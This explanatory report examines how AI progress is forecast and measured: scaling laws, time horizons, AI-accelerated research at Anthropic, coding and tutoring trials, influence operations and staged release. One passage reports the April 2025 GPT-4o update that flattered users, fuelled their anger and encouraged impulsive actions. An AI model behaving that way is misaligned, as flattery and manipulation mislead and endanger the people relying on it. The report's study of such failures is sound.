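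Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. All of these fits give similar values for the recent past but very different forecasts. The pair of lines implies steady progress from now on, while the hyperbola implies explosive progress. The pair fits well in hindsight, but someone who extended the first line before reasoning models existed would not have predicted the second.

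Another possible break came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index, its models had been gaining about 15.7 points a year. Mythos Preview scored roughly 161, compared with 153 for Opus 4.6. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast, so two months brought 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* presents this calculation. Its author, who had recently written about the future pace of AI, admitted to having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump.

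The 8.6-month figure is based on very little data. Dividing the eight-point gain by the old pace gives about six months, and starting the new trend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, lowers the speed-up from 4.28 to 1.86. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Mythos Preview as probably an outlier. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered the most plausible explanations for the jump to be a fluke, Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, or an unusually large increase in training. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as big. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret. Outsiders can't tell whether the jump came from size, which would mean returns to scale were still strong in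 2026, or from a new research idea, in which case it is little evidence about those returns.

Later evidence makes the outlier theory less convincing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on models that Anthropic had not released, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace, a reading that the internal models ruled out.

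### Why a trend doesn't show where it ends

Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If *y* is the time horizon and *K* its ceiling, the growth rate on such a curve is *r*(1 − *y/K*), where *r* is the initial rate. While *y* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect.

Suppose horizons will level off at 1,000 hours and have now reached 40. Growth would be only 4% slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 110 days would have lengthened to about 115. If the ceiling were 10,000 hours, the doubling time would have lengthened by less than half a day. No one can measure doubling times that precisely. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data: tiny differences in the early points lead to very different ceilings.

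A scaling law has the same weakness, even though it includes a floor, *E*. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann's data in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) and fitted the formula again. For the model with 10 billion parameters in the earlier example, their fit also gives a loss of 2.13. But it puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69, so after the hundredfold larger run the loss could fall by another 0.14 instead of 0.22. Even the true floor would be a limit on predicting that kind of text, and we couldn't tell from it which abilities a model gains as its loss approaches that limit.

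Test scores cannot rise above 100%, even if the ability they measure keeps improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 98% on the hardest level of a mathematics test called FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither score can rise much further. An index that combines tests can track progress for longer, but it hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while on software alone Fable leads by 167 to 164.

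*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem. Saying that returns are shrinking requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and AI has no such scale. The same series of models can show shrinking returns in loss, steady gains on an index and exponential growth in time horizon. A claim about returns to scale is therefore incomplete without a stated measure, which for most decisions should be a specific task.

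A disappointing large run doesn't prove that returns have ended either. Greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that by August 2025 developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, with no very large jumps in ability. He had seen fairly good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by then. They hadn't, but Opus 4.6 passed that mark six months later.

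Large runs can disappoint for reasons unrelated to any limit, such as having too little data for the model's size. If the developer in the earlier example increases the model to 100 billion parameters but keeps the same 200 billion tokens, the loss falls from 2.13 to only 2.05, instead of to 1.91. The developer might wrongly conclude that scale had stopped working. DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, suffered from a similar imbalance. Hoffmann and colleagues beat it with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size that used the same computing power and more than four times the data.

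A disappointing result from a big training run is evidence that returns to scale have ended, but it is far from proof, because bugs or poor data can also cause one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that returns have ended, and that a big run would disappoint 90% of the time if they had and 30% of the time if they hadn't. After one disappointing run, the forecaster should raise the 30% to 56%, which might be enough to change an investment decision.

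### What can be forecast without building

The inputs to a training run are much easier to forecast than its results, because chip factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates how far training can grow given the limits set by electricity, chip production, data and delays in moving information between chips. It concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations will probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips the tightest constraints.

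Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ calculations to train, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites growth in computing power of three to four times a year. At 3.5 times a year, training runs would become about 150 times as large in four years. By Hoffmann's formula, that would cut the avoidable loss by slightly more than half, if developers can find enough data to match. A forecaster can therefore roughly estimate how big training runs could be in 2030 and what their loss would be without building anything, but what a model with that loss could do is still unknown.

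Money may run out before the other inputs. Continuing to scale at this pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Todd writes that the price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could buy about 43% more computing power each year, and would need 13 years for a hundredfold increase that now takes less than four. But price trends can reverse, and in early 2026 computing power became 30% more expensive in four months.

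The forum post also predicted an earlier slowdown, in 2026 or 2027, for a different reason. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Once this took up a large share of their computing power, they could no longer expand it so easily. The argument was sensible, but in November 2026 horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

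If progress slows, it will matter whether developers have run out of money or greater scale has stopped improving their models. Either would flatten METR's chart, but a rival that found more money could pull ahead again in the first case and would be wasting it in the second. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would have to plot ability against computing power instead of time. Developers know how much computing power went into their own models, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figures for recent ones.

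## How fast AI could speed up its own development

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and by finding training methods and model designs that get more ability out of the same chips. AI systems now do part of this research, so a better system can help its developer build the next one sooner. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development (R&D) into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They note that most tests of AI's research ability cover software engineering, and far fewer cover how well it chooses ideas.

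Takeoff speed depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A formula from growth economics gives the exact condition for this, but its inputs are hard to estimate.

### The feedback model

*dA/dt = k · A^φ · R^λ*

*A* is the level of the software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises, *R* is the amount of research, and *k* is a constant that sets the units.

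The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return to extra research. If λ is 0.8, doubling *R* makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects later progress. If φ is 1, every doubling of *A* takes the same amount of research. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes more research than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

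While people do all the research, *R* grows only as fast as a developer can hire staff and buy chips. Once AI does the research, *R* rises with *A*. In the simplest case, doubling *A* also doubles *R*, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(φ + λ). If φ + λ is above 1, the speed more than doubles, so the next doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. If the sum is below 1, the next doubling takes longer. The table works through a sum of 1.2 and a sum of 0.8, with a first doubling of 12 months in both:

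| Doubling of *A* | λ = 0.8, φ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. In the first case, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. That is impossible, so the formula must break down at some point, but we can't tell from it where. In the second case, progress never stops, though its percentage rate keeps falling.

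### Experiments need chips

Critics object most to the assumption that research output doubles whenever the software gets twice as good. Ideas are of little use until someone tests them, and testing requires chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore treats labour and computing power as joint inputs, each limiting how useful the other can be.

Suppose labour and computing power count equally, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If AI doubles the labour but the developer has no more chips, *R* rises by only 41%. This halves the contribution of λ, from 0.8 to 0.4. With a φ of 0.4, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8, which turns the accelerating case in the table into the slowing one.

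One reply is that developers keep buying chips. Under Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Tadepalli also uses, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applied the rule in July 2026, when computing power was tripling every year. Tripling computing power multiplies research input by 1.6 even if labour doesn't change. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research input would be 5.1 times as high. But some of that increase would be needed just to keep progress at its old pace, since discoveries get harder.

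The other reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. Someone who reaches the same conclusion with half the experiments has, in effect, twice as many chips. Better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, although developers may have to test some ideas on nearly full-size models, which keep growing. Chan and colleagues conclude that a shortage of computing power could dampen the acceleration but that at least some speed-up seems plausible.

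### Why past data don't settle it

In principle, past growth rates could show which side of the threshold AI is on. If software and research have both grown at steady rates, the software growth rate divided by the research growth rate equals λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1.

However, the result is very sensitive to errors. Suppose software has doubled once a year while research has doubled 1.2 times a year. The ratio is 0.83, so the feedback would fade. If researchers have overestimated the growth of research by a quarter, the true ratio is 1.04 and the feedback would accelerate.

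Labour and computing power have mostly grown together, so even perfect measurements of that period would not show what happens when AI multiplies the labour and computing power grows more slowly. The labour was also human. Copies of one AI model might all have the same ideas, which would lower λ, or they might share results so quickly that they duplicate less work than people do.

AI also changes the work that researchers are trying to measure. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly allowed or forbade software developers to use AI on each task. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later trial, more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI, and in February 2026 METR judged that this had probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards. METR also couldn't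 reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It believed AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

Companies can instead ask their staff how much more they produce with AI. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median respondent said AI had made their output four times as large. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, wanted to know what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR thought an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

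### Working backwards from code

Kwa's July note starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Research output didn't necessarily rise eightfold, since coding is only part of research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, according to a standard economic formula.

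The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning. Kwa found that the estimated rise in total output hardly depends on how well code substitutes for that work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved their time to other work, so they must code at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they will spend most of the day coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough. Across this range, total output rises by a factor of 2.75 to 2.91. Allowing for AI to help less with high-stakes code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

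The amount of code produced can overstate the gain from AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI inflates Anthropic's code by a factor in the middle of that range, the gain falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the links between a project's tasks. One reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

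Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, but he stressed that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic could partly resolve the dispute by checking how useful its extra code is, which outsiders can't do.

AI can make researchers much more productive while speeding up their company's progress only modestly. Under Greenblatt's rule, 2.8 times the labour with the same computing power makes progress only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI fell well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

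### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's November 2026 assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, headcount and the use of AI.

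The public evidence for the central estimate of a doubled pace is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that the company might tune its models to tests less than its rivals do. The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and scores on some of its tests are nearing the maximum.

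METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI credited with an earlier acceleration, don't easily explain this one, because they arrived well before October 2025 and were already part of the earlier pace. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

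It also differs sharply from what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in the spring, when it credited human research. According to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company had checked this by interviewing the people involved. Both accounts could be right if AI became much more useful over the summer, as Amodei said it did.

Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause, the computing power that researchers use for experiments could still be one, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, because AI may have given Anthropic the reason to buy the chips. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government that wants to slow the feedback, since it shows how much a limit on chips for experiments might achieve.

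Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Progress comes from software and training compute, and training compute is not growing any faster than before. For the total to double, software must now advance three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three. If labour and computing power count equally in finding better software, labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so her rough estimate is a tenfold increase in labour.

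A factor of ten here means that the same researchers think, read and type ten times as fast, which would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12. The similarity between the two figures is encouraging, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on it, because the developers in that trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them.

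### Can AI choose the experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability that matters most for the objection about chips by giving AI models eight open-ended research problems. On each problem, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so coding skill didn't affect the comparison. The study then compared how much computing power the model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert.

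Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the 24 experts, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be very small. Efficiency had been doubling every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, they found that the doubling time stayed at 14.6 months. Both results can be true. If extra experiments add little to a score, a slightly better model can match the human score with far fewer experiments, so a steady gain in quality looks like an explosive gain in efficiency. Which measure matters depends on whether a developer wants to make the same discoveries with less computing power or to make better discoveries.

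TasteVal gives a model a problem and measures how well the model investigates it. Current models seem weaker at a different skill, coming up with good new ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals roughly matched the broad directions of the published research but were much less close to its concrete approaches. Because this comparison measures resemblance to human research, it would penalise a good idea that nobody else had. A fairer test might ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it hasn't seen, but this wouldn't be a fair test of later models whose training data described the human method.

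A company can speed up a good deal while people still supply the ideas, as METR's findings suggest Anthropic did. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life".

### What forecasters expected

Many specialists underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

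METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, examined what might follow if automation compressed many years of progress into months. It suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. In November 2026, Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take a little over a year for agents that can do a week's work to become able to do a three-month project, and the forecast of "under a decade" would be correct but of little use to anyone deciding what to do in 2026.

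### What a twofold speed-up says about a tenfold one

The November measurement rules out the view that AI can't speed up research much until it fully replaces researchers. METR's review in May had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large speed-up before then. The measurement is also enough for some decisions. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace, so the company can act on it without knowing whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. The date of crossing such a threshold is still uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

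Under Greenblatt's rule, with a fixed number of chips, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour, and increasing it tenfold takes 66 times as much. AI might eventually provide that much labour.

Suppose instead that each discovery takes 100 days, with 55 days of researchers' work and 45 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the researchers 11 times as fast, their work takes five days and the total falls to 50, so the pace doubles. Even if AI made them infinitely fast, each discovery would still take 45 days, so the pace could never exceed about 2.2 times the original. A twofold speed-up is therefore consistent with both accounts, but a tenfold speed-up is possible only under the earlier one.

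The measurement could also understate how fast development will become. Anthropic reached its current pace while people were still making the most important contributions. If AI took those over, research would no longer have to wait for people, and the pace might jump. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. However, the factors that limit a tenfold speed-up may not be visible at a twofold one.

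A developer could learn more by running a test inside the company, giving some teams much more AI labour with their usual share of computing power, and other teams more of both. If the first group soon stopped gaining while the second kept improving, computing power would be the limit. Chan and colleagues already recommend that companies track how they distribute computing power, which would be fairly easy. But the test would cover only as much labour as existing models can supply. A developer can't test the effect of 66 times the labour until it has AI that can supply that much, and by then it will have gone through most of the process it wanted to predict.

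Watching the trend for signs of acceleration also gives a late warning. The top of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's pace is about 1.9 times the bottom. The doubling times in the table's two cases don't differ by that factor until the fourth doubling, which takes 7.9 months in one case and 18.2 in the other. A developer whose measurements were no more precise than METR's might not know which case it was in until its software was about 16 times as good as at the start.

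## What only wide use reveals about value and misuse

Even if a developer knew exactly how capable its next model would be, it couldn't tell how much good or harm people would do with it. Tests inside a company measure what the model can do when testers ask. Once the model is public, its users decide what to ask, and a few want to cause harm.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Users change their work to suit the tool. In an example from METR (2026), researchers have AI build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to their project. Timing this task would show a huge gain in speed, even though the dashboard hardly changed the value of the research.

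Organisations adapt too, but slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) expresses a company's gain from AI as *A · k · m*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the company's own ability to use the models (its data, trained staff and ways of checking output) and *m* is the quality of the models on the market. For the same task and model, a company with a *k* of 0.1 gains a tenth as much as one with a *k* of 1, and it can't raise *k* just by waiting for a better model. A laboratory learns almost nothing about *k*, even though it can measure *m*.

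Adversaries know things about their own trade that the developer's testers don't, which helps them find untested uses.

Wide use can reveal rare failures that smaller tests are likely to miss. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one conversation in a million. The chance that 10,000 tests all miss it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 99%. At 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. A 95% chance of seeing the fault takes roughly three million conversations, which a developer could collect in three days by releasing the model to 1% of its users.

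Testers can improve these odds by searching for the fault. If well-chosen prompts make it a thousand times as common, 10,000 tests should produce about ten cases, but the testers must first suspect that the fault exists. If it depends on a situation that none of the tests includes, repeating them will never reveal it. After release, somebody still has to notice the fault. If one in a hundred of the people affected reports it, the company gets one report a day, mixed in with every other complaint.

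### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Early laboratory studies of AI coding tools were encouraging. In one, developers finished an exercise 56% faster with AI. But the exercise, writing a very basic web server, was unlike most professional programming and probably close to code the model had seen in training. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* and ran a more realistic trial at METR.

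In the trial mentioned earlier, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had sped them up. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time by an average of 24%, while economists and machine-learning specialists had forecast average cuts of 39% and 38%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's. METR began a second trial that August, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do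 them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

Wide use of a technology can undermine the experiment that would measure its value. Researchers can most easily find people willing to work without the technology before it has spread, but results from that stage will soon be out of date. By the time the technology is good enough for everybody to want a precise estimate of its value, many of the people who gain most from it will refuse to be in the comparison group.

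Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median reported speedup was 3 times. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

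### Four trials of AI tutors

AI tutors do well under controlled conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Trials in ordinary classrooms during the same period had much less consistent results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their mathematics lessons. Teachers planned the lessons, and pupils worked on them in pairs. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly chosen year groups spent their remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor one click away.

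The University of Maryland's provost wanted evidence before offering an AI assistant to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave the assistant to 15 of 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students between them (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build whatever AI tools they thought their classes needed (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*).

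The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Setting | Students' use of the AI | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, school mathematics | 69% reached the 12 hours requested | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, remedial mathematics | The median student wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
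| Maryland, university courses | About 15% ever used it | −0.37 among sections of the same course |
| 19 universities, mostly applied science and mathematics | Varied from class to class | +0.32 |

The Tennessee gains were about as large as those students get from practising on Khan Academy without AI. Students had to attend the sessions but didn't have to ask for help, and they wrote to the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of their messages were just an answer or a suggested prompt they had clicked. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the tutoring, but much better evidence about how rarely struggling students ask for it.

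Specialists could have foreseen this, since they have long complained that only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers intend. Google had modest expectations for the same reason, and the heavy use in Sierra Leone surprised its researchers. Making the AI part of a teacher-led lesson may explain the difference, but the countries, pupils and tools differed as well. The pupils who were already good at mathematics also gained the most, so we can learn little from the average about those who were behind.

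There is reason to doubt the Maryland result. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the assistant is unlikely to have had such a large effect because so few students used it. If the whole effect came through the 15% who tried it, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student into the bottom 1%. Liu and colleagues found that participation in online course activities also fell steeply, so the assistant may have changed how instructors ran their courses. But with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could account for much of the gap. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

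Li and colleagues measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams, which makes their positive result more convincing. They attribute it to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. However, their confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, and they couldn't tell which tools had worked. A university that wants the same benefit would have to repeat much of the experiment with its own staff.

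### Propaganda and flattery

In May 2024, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of getting anyone to read the results (Michigan Public, 2024). In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Nimmo's forecast had held up fairly well. Stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

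But AI had become useful for getting articles into those outlets. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish and pitch their articles. Small outlets published almost 100 of them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, says in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. Nimmo had treated writing and distribution as separate problems, but good writing helps with distribution when an editor has to be convinced.

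The Russians' use of ChatGPT would have been harder to anticipate. They mostly had it write progress reports for their superiors, which helped OpenAI catch them. Testers can check whether a model will write propaganda, but a progress report looks like ordinary office work. The Russians also ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently believed it was genuine and produced much of its material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

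Even with the operators' own reports, OpenAI couldn't be sure what the operators had achieved. One report described tricking schools in Peru into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist. News of an event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for him. But in reports to their superiors, the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

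On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The flattery had little to do with rare events or hostile users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

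A few hundred tests might have been enough to find the model's flattery if any of them had measured it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style. Before release, a handful of them warned that the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because ordinary users in a small trial had rated the new version well in a comparison with the old one. The testers' warning was more useful than the trial, which was misleading because people tend to like being flattered.

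### The case for releasing in stages

These cases bear on iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing models step by step. The argument for it depends on four claims:

- Some benefits and harms appear only in real use.
- A limited or early release reveals them while they are still small.
- The developer notices them and can correct them before going further.
- The lessons still apply to the next model.

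The tutor trials are strong evidence that real use reveals things a laboratory can't, at least about benefits. The flattering update is a weaker example, because OpenAI could have found the problem beforehand by testing for it.

A limited release is good at exposing faults that affect individual users. It reveals much less about effects that appear only when a whole industry changes, such as the shortage of senior programmers discussed earlier. It may also miss misuse, since a small group of early users may include no propagandists, or none who reveal what they are doing.

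How quickly a developer can correct a mistake depends on what went wrong. OpenAI began to remove the flattering update within three days because users complained at once. Harm to learning takes at least a term to measure. In the autumn of 2025, Liu and colleagues studied an assistant built on GPT-4o. Their results appeared a year later, after developers had released several generations of better models. If a developer has let people download the model, it can't correct the mistake because it can't recall the copies.

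Findings about AI's value can quickly become outdated. In early 2025 AI slowed experienced programmers down, but within a year it was probably speeding them up. Findings about how people behave may last longer, since a student who won't ask one AI tutor for help may not ask a better one either.

Even if all four claims are true, critics can object that the people who bear the harm often didn't choose the experiment. Someone who opens ChatGPT has accepted some risk, but a Peruvian pupil at a school event and a motorist beside a driverless car have not. In Maryland, the instructors who got the assistant were chosen at random, and the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university. A defender of early release could answer that delay also harms people, since keeping driverless cars off the road leads to more injuries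 if they crash less often than human drivers. That is a good answer once the benefit is established, but a company can't use it to justify a release meant to find out whether the benefit exists.

Another objection is that the public takes part in the experiment while the company keeps the data. Only OpenAI could read the Russian operators' conversations, and it decided what to publish about them. Data on what customers want are also commercially valuable, so a developer has a reason to release early even if it expects to learn nothing about safety. Outside researchers could check the developer's claims if it had to share anonymised records with them.

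Releasing a model also helps rivals copy it. They can question it to see what is possible and train their own models on its answers. A developer can avoid this by using its best models only internally, but then outsiders learn very little about them. Some of what rivals learn is useful to everyone, however. Any developer that read OpenAI's account of the update that made its model flatter users knew to test for the same fault.

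### Smaller experiments

Developers and regulators can run a pilot, which is a step between laboratory testing and release to the whole public. Tewari's model compares a pilot with waiting. Suppose installing an AI system next year will cost a clinic $100,000, and the system will be worth either $80,000 or $160,000 to it, with equal chances. A clinic that waits to find out will install it only in the better case, for an average gain of $30,000. If a pilot makes the clinic 50% better at using AI, the two values rise to $120,000 and $240,000. The clinic will then install the system either way and gain $80,000 on average, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than $50,000.

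If the clinic learned nothing from the pilot that it could use later, waiting would be better. Tewari, a venture investor, counts only the company's own gains and leaves out competition. Including a rival would strengthen the case for running the pilot, and including harm to patients would weaken it.

A regulator can also run a pilot in stages, loosening supervision as evidence builds. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of products applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

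The stages are good at catching common mistakes. If the AI chose badly for one patient in 20, a physician would almost certainly see a case among the first 100 and could stop it before the patient got the drug. But a dangerous mistake that the AI made once in 1,000 patients would have only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500, and one it made once in 10,000 would have a 5% chance. The short list of drugs probably protects patients from rare mistakes more than the stages do, because it limits the damage a bad choice can do. For the same reason, a good record with acne cream would be poor evidence for letting the AI prescribe heart drugs.

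The staged reviews don't show whether the AI prescribes better than doctors. The state would need to assign patients at random to the AI or a doctor to find out. If doctors chose badly for 2% of patients and the AI for 4%, a trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many as the pilot covers before it moves to weekly samples.

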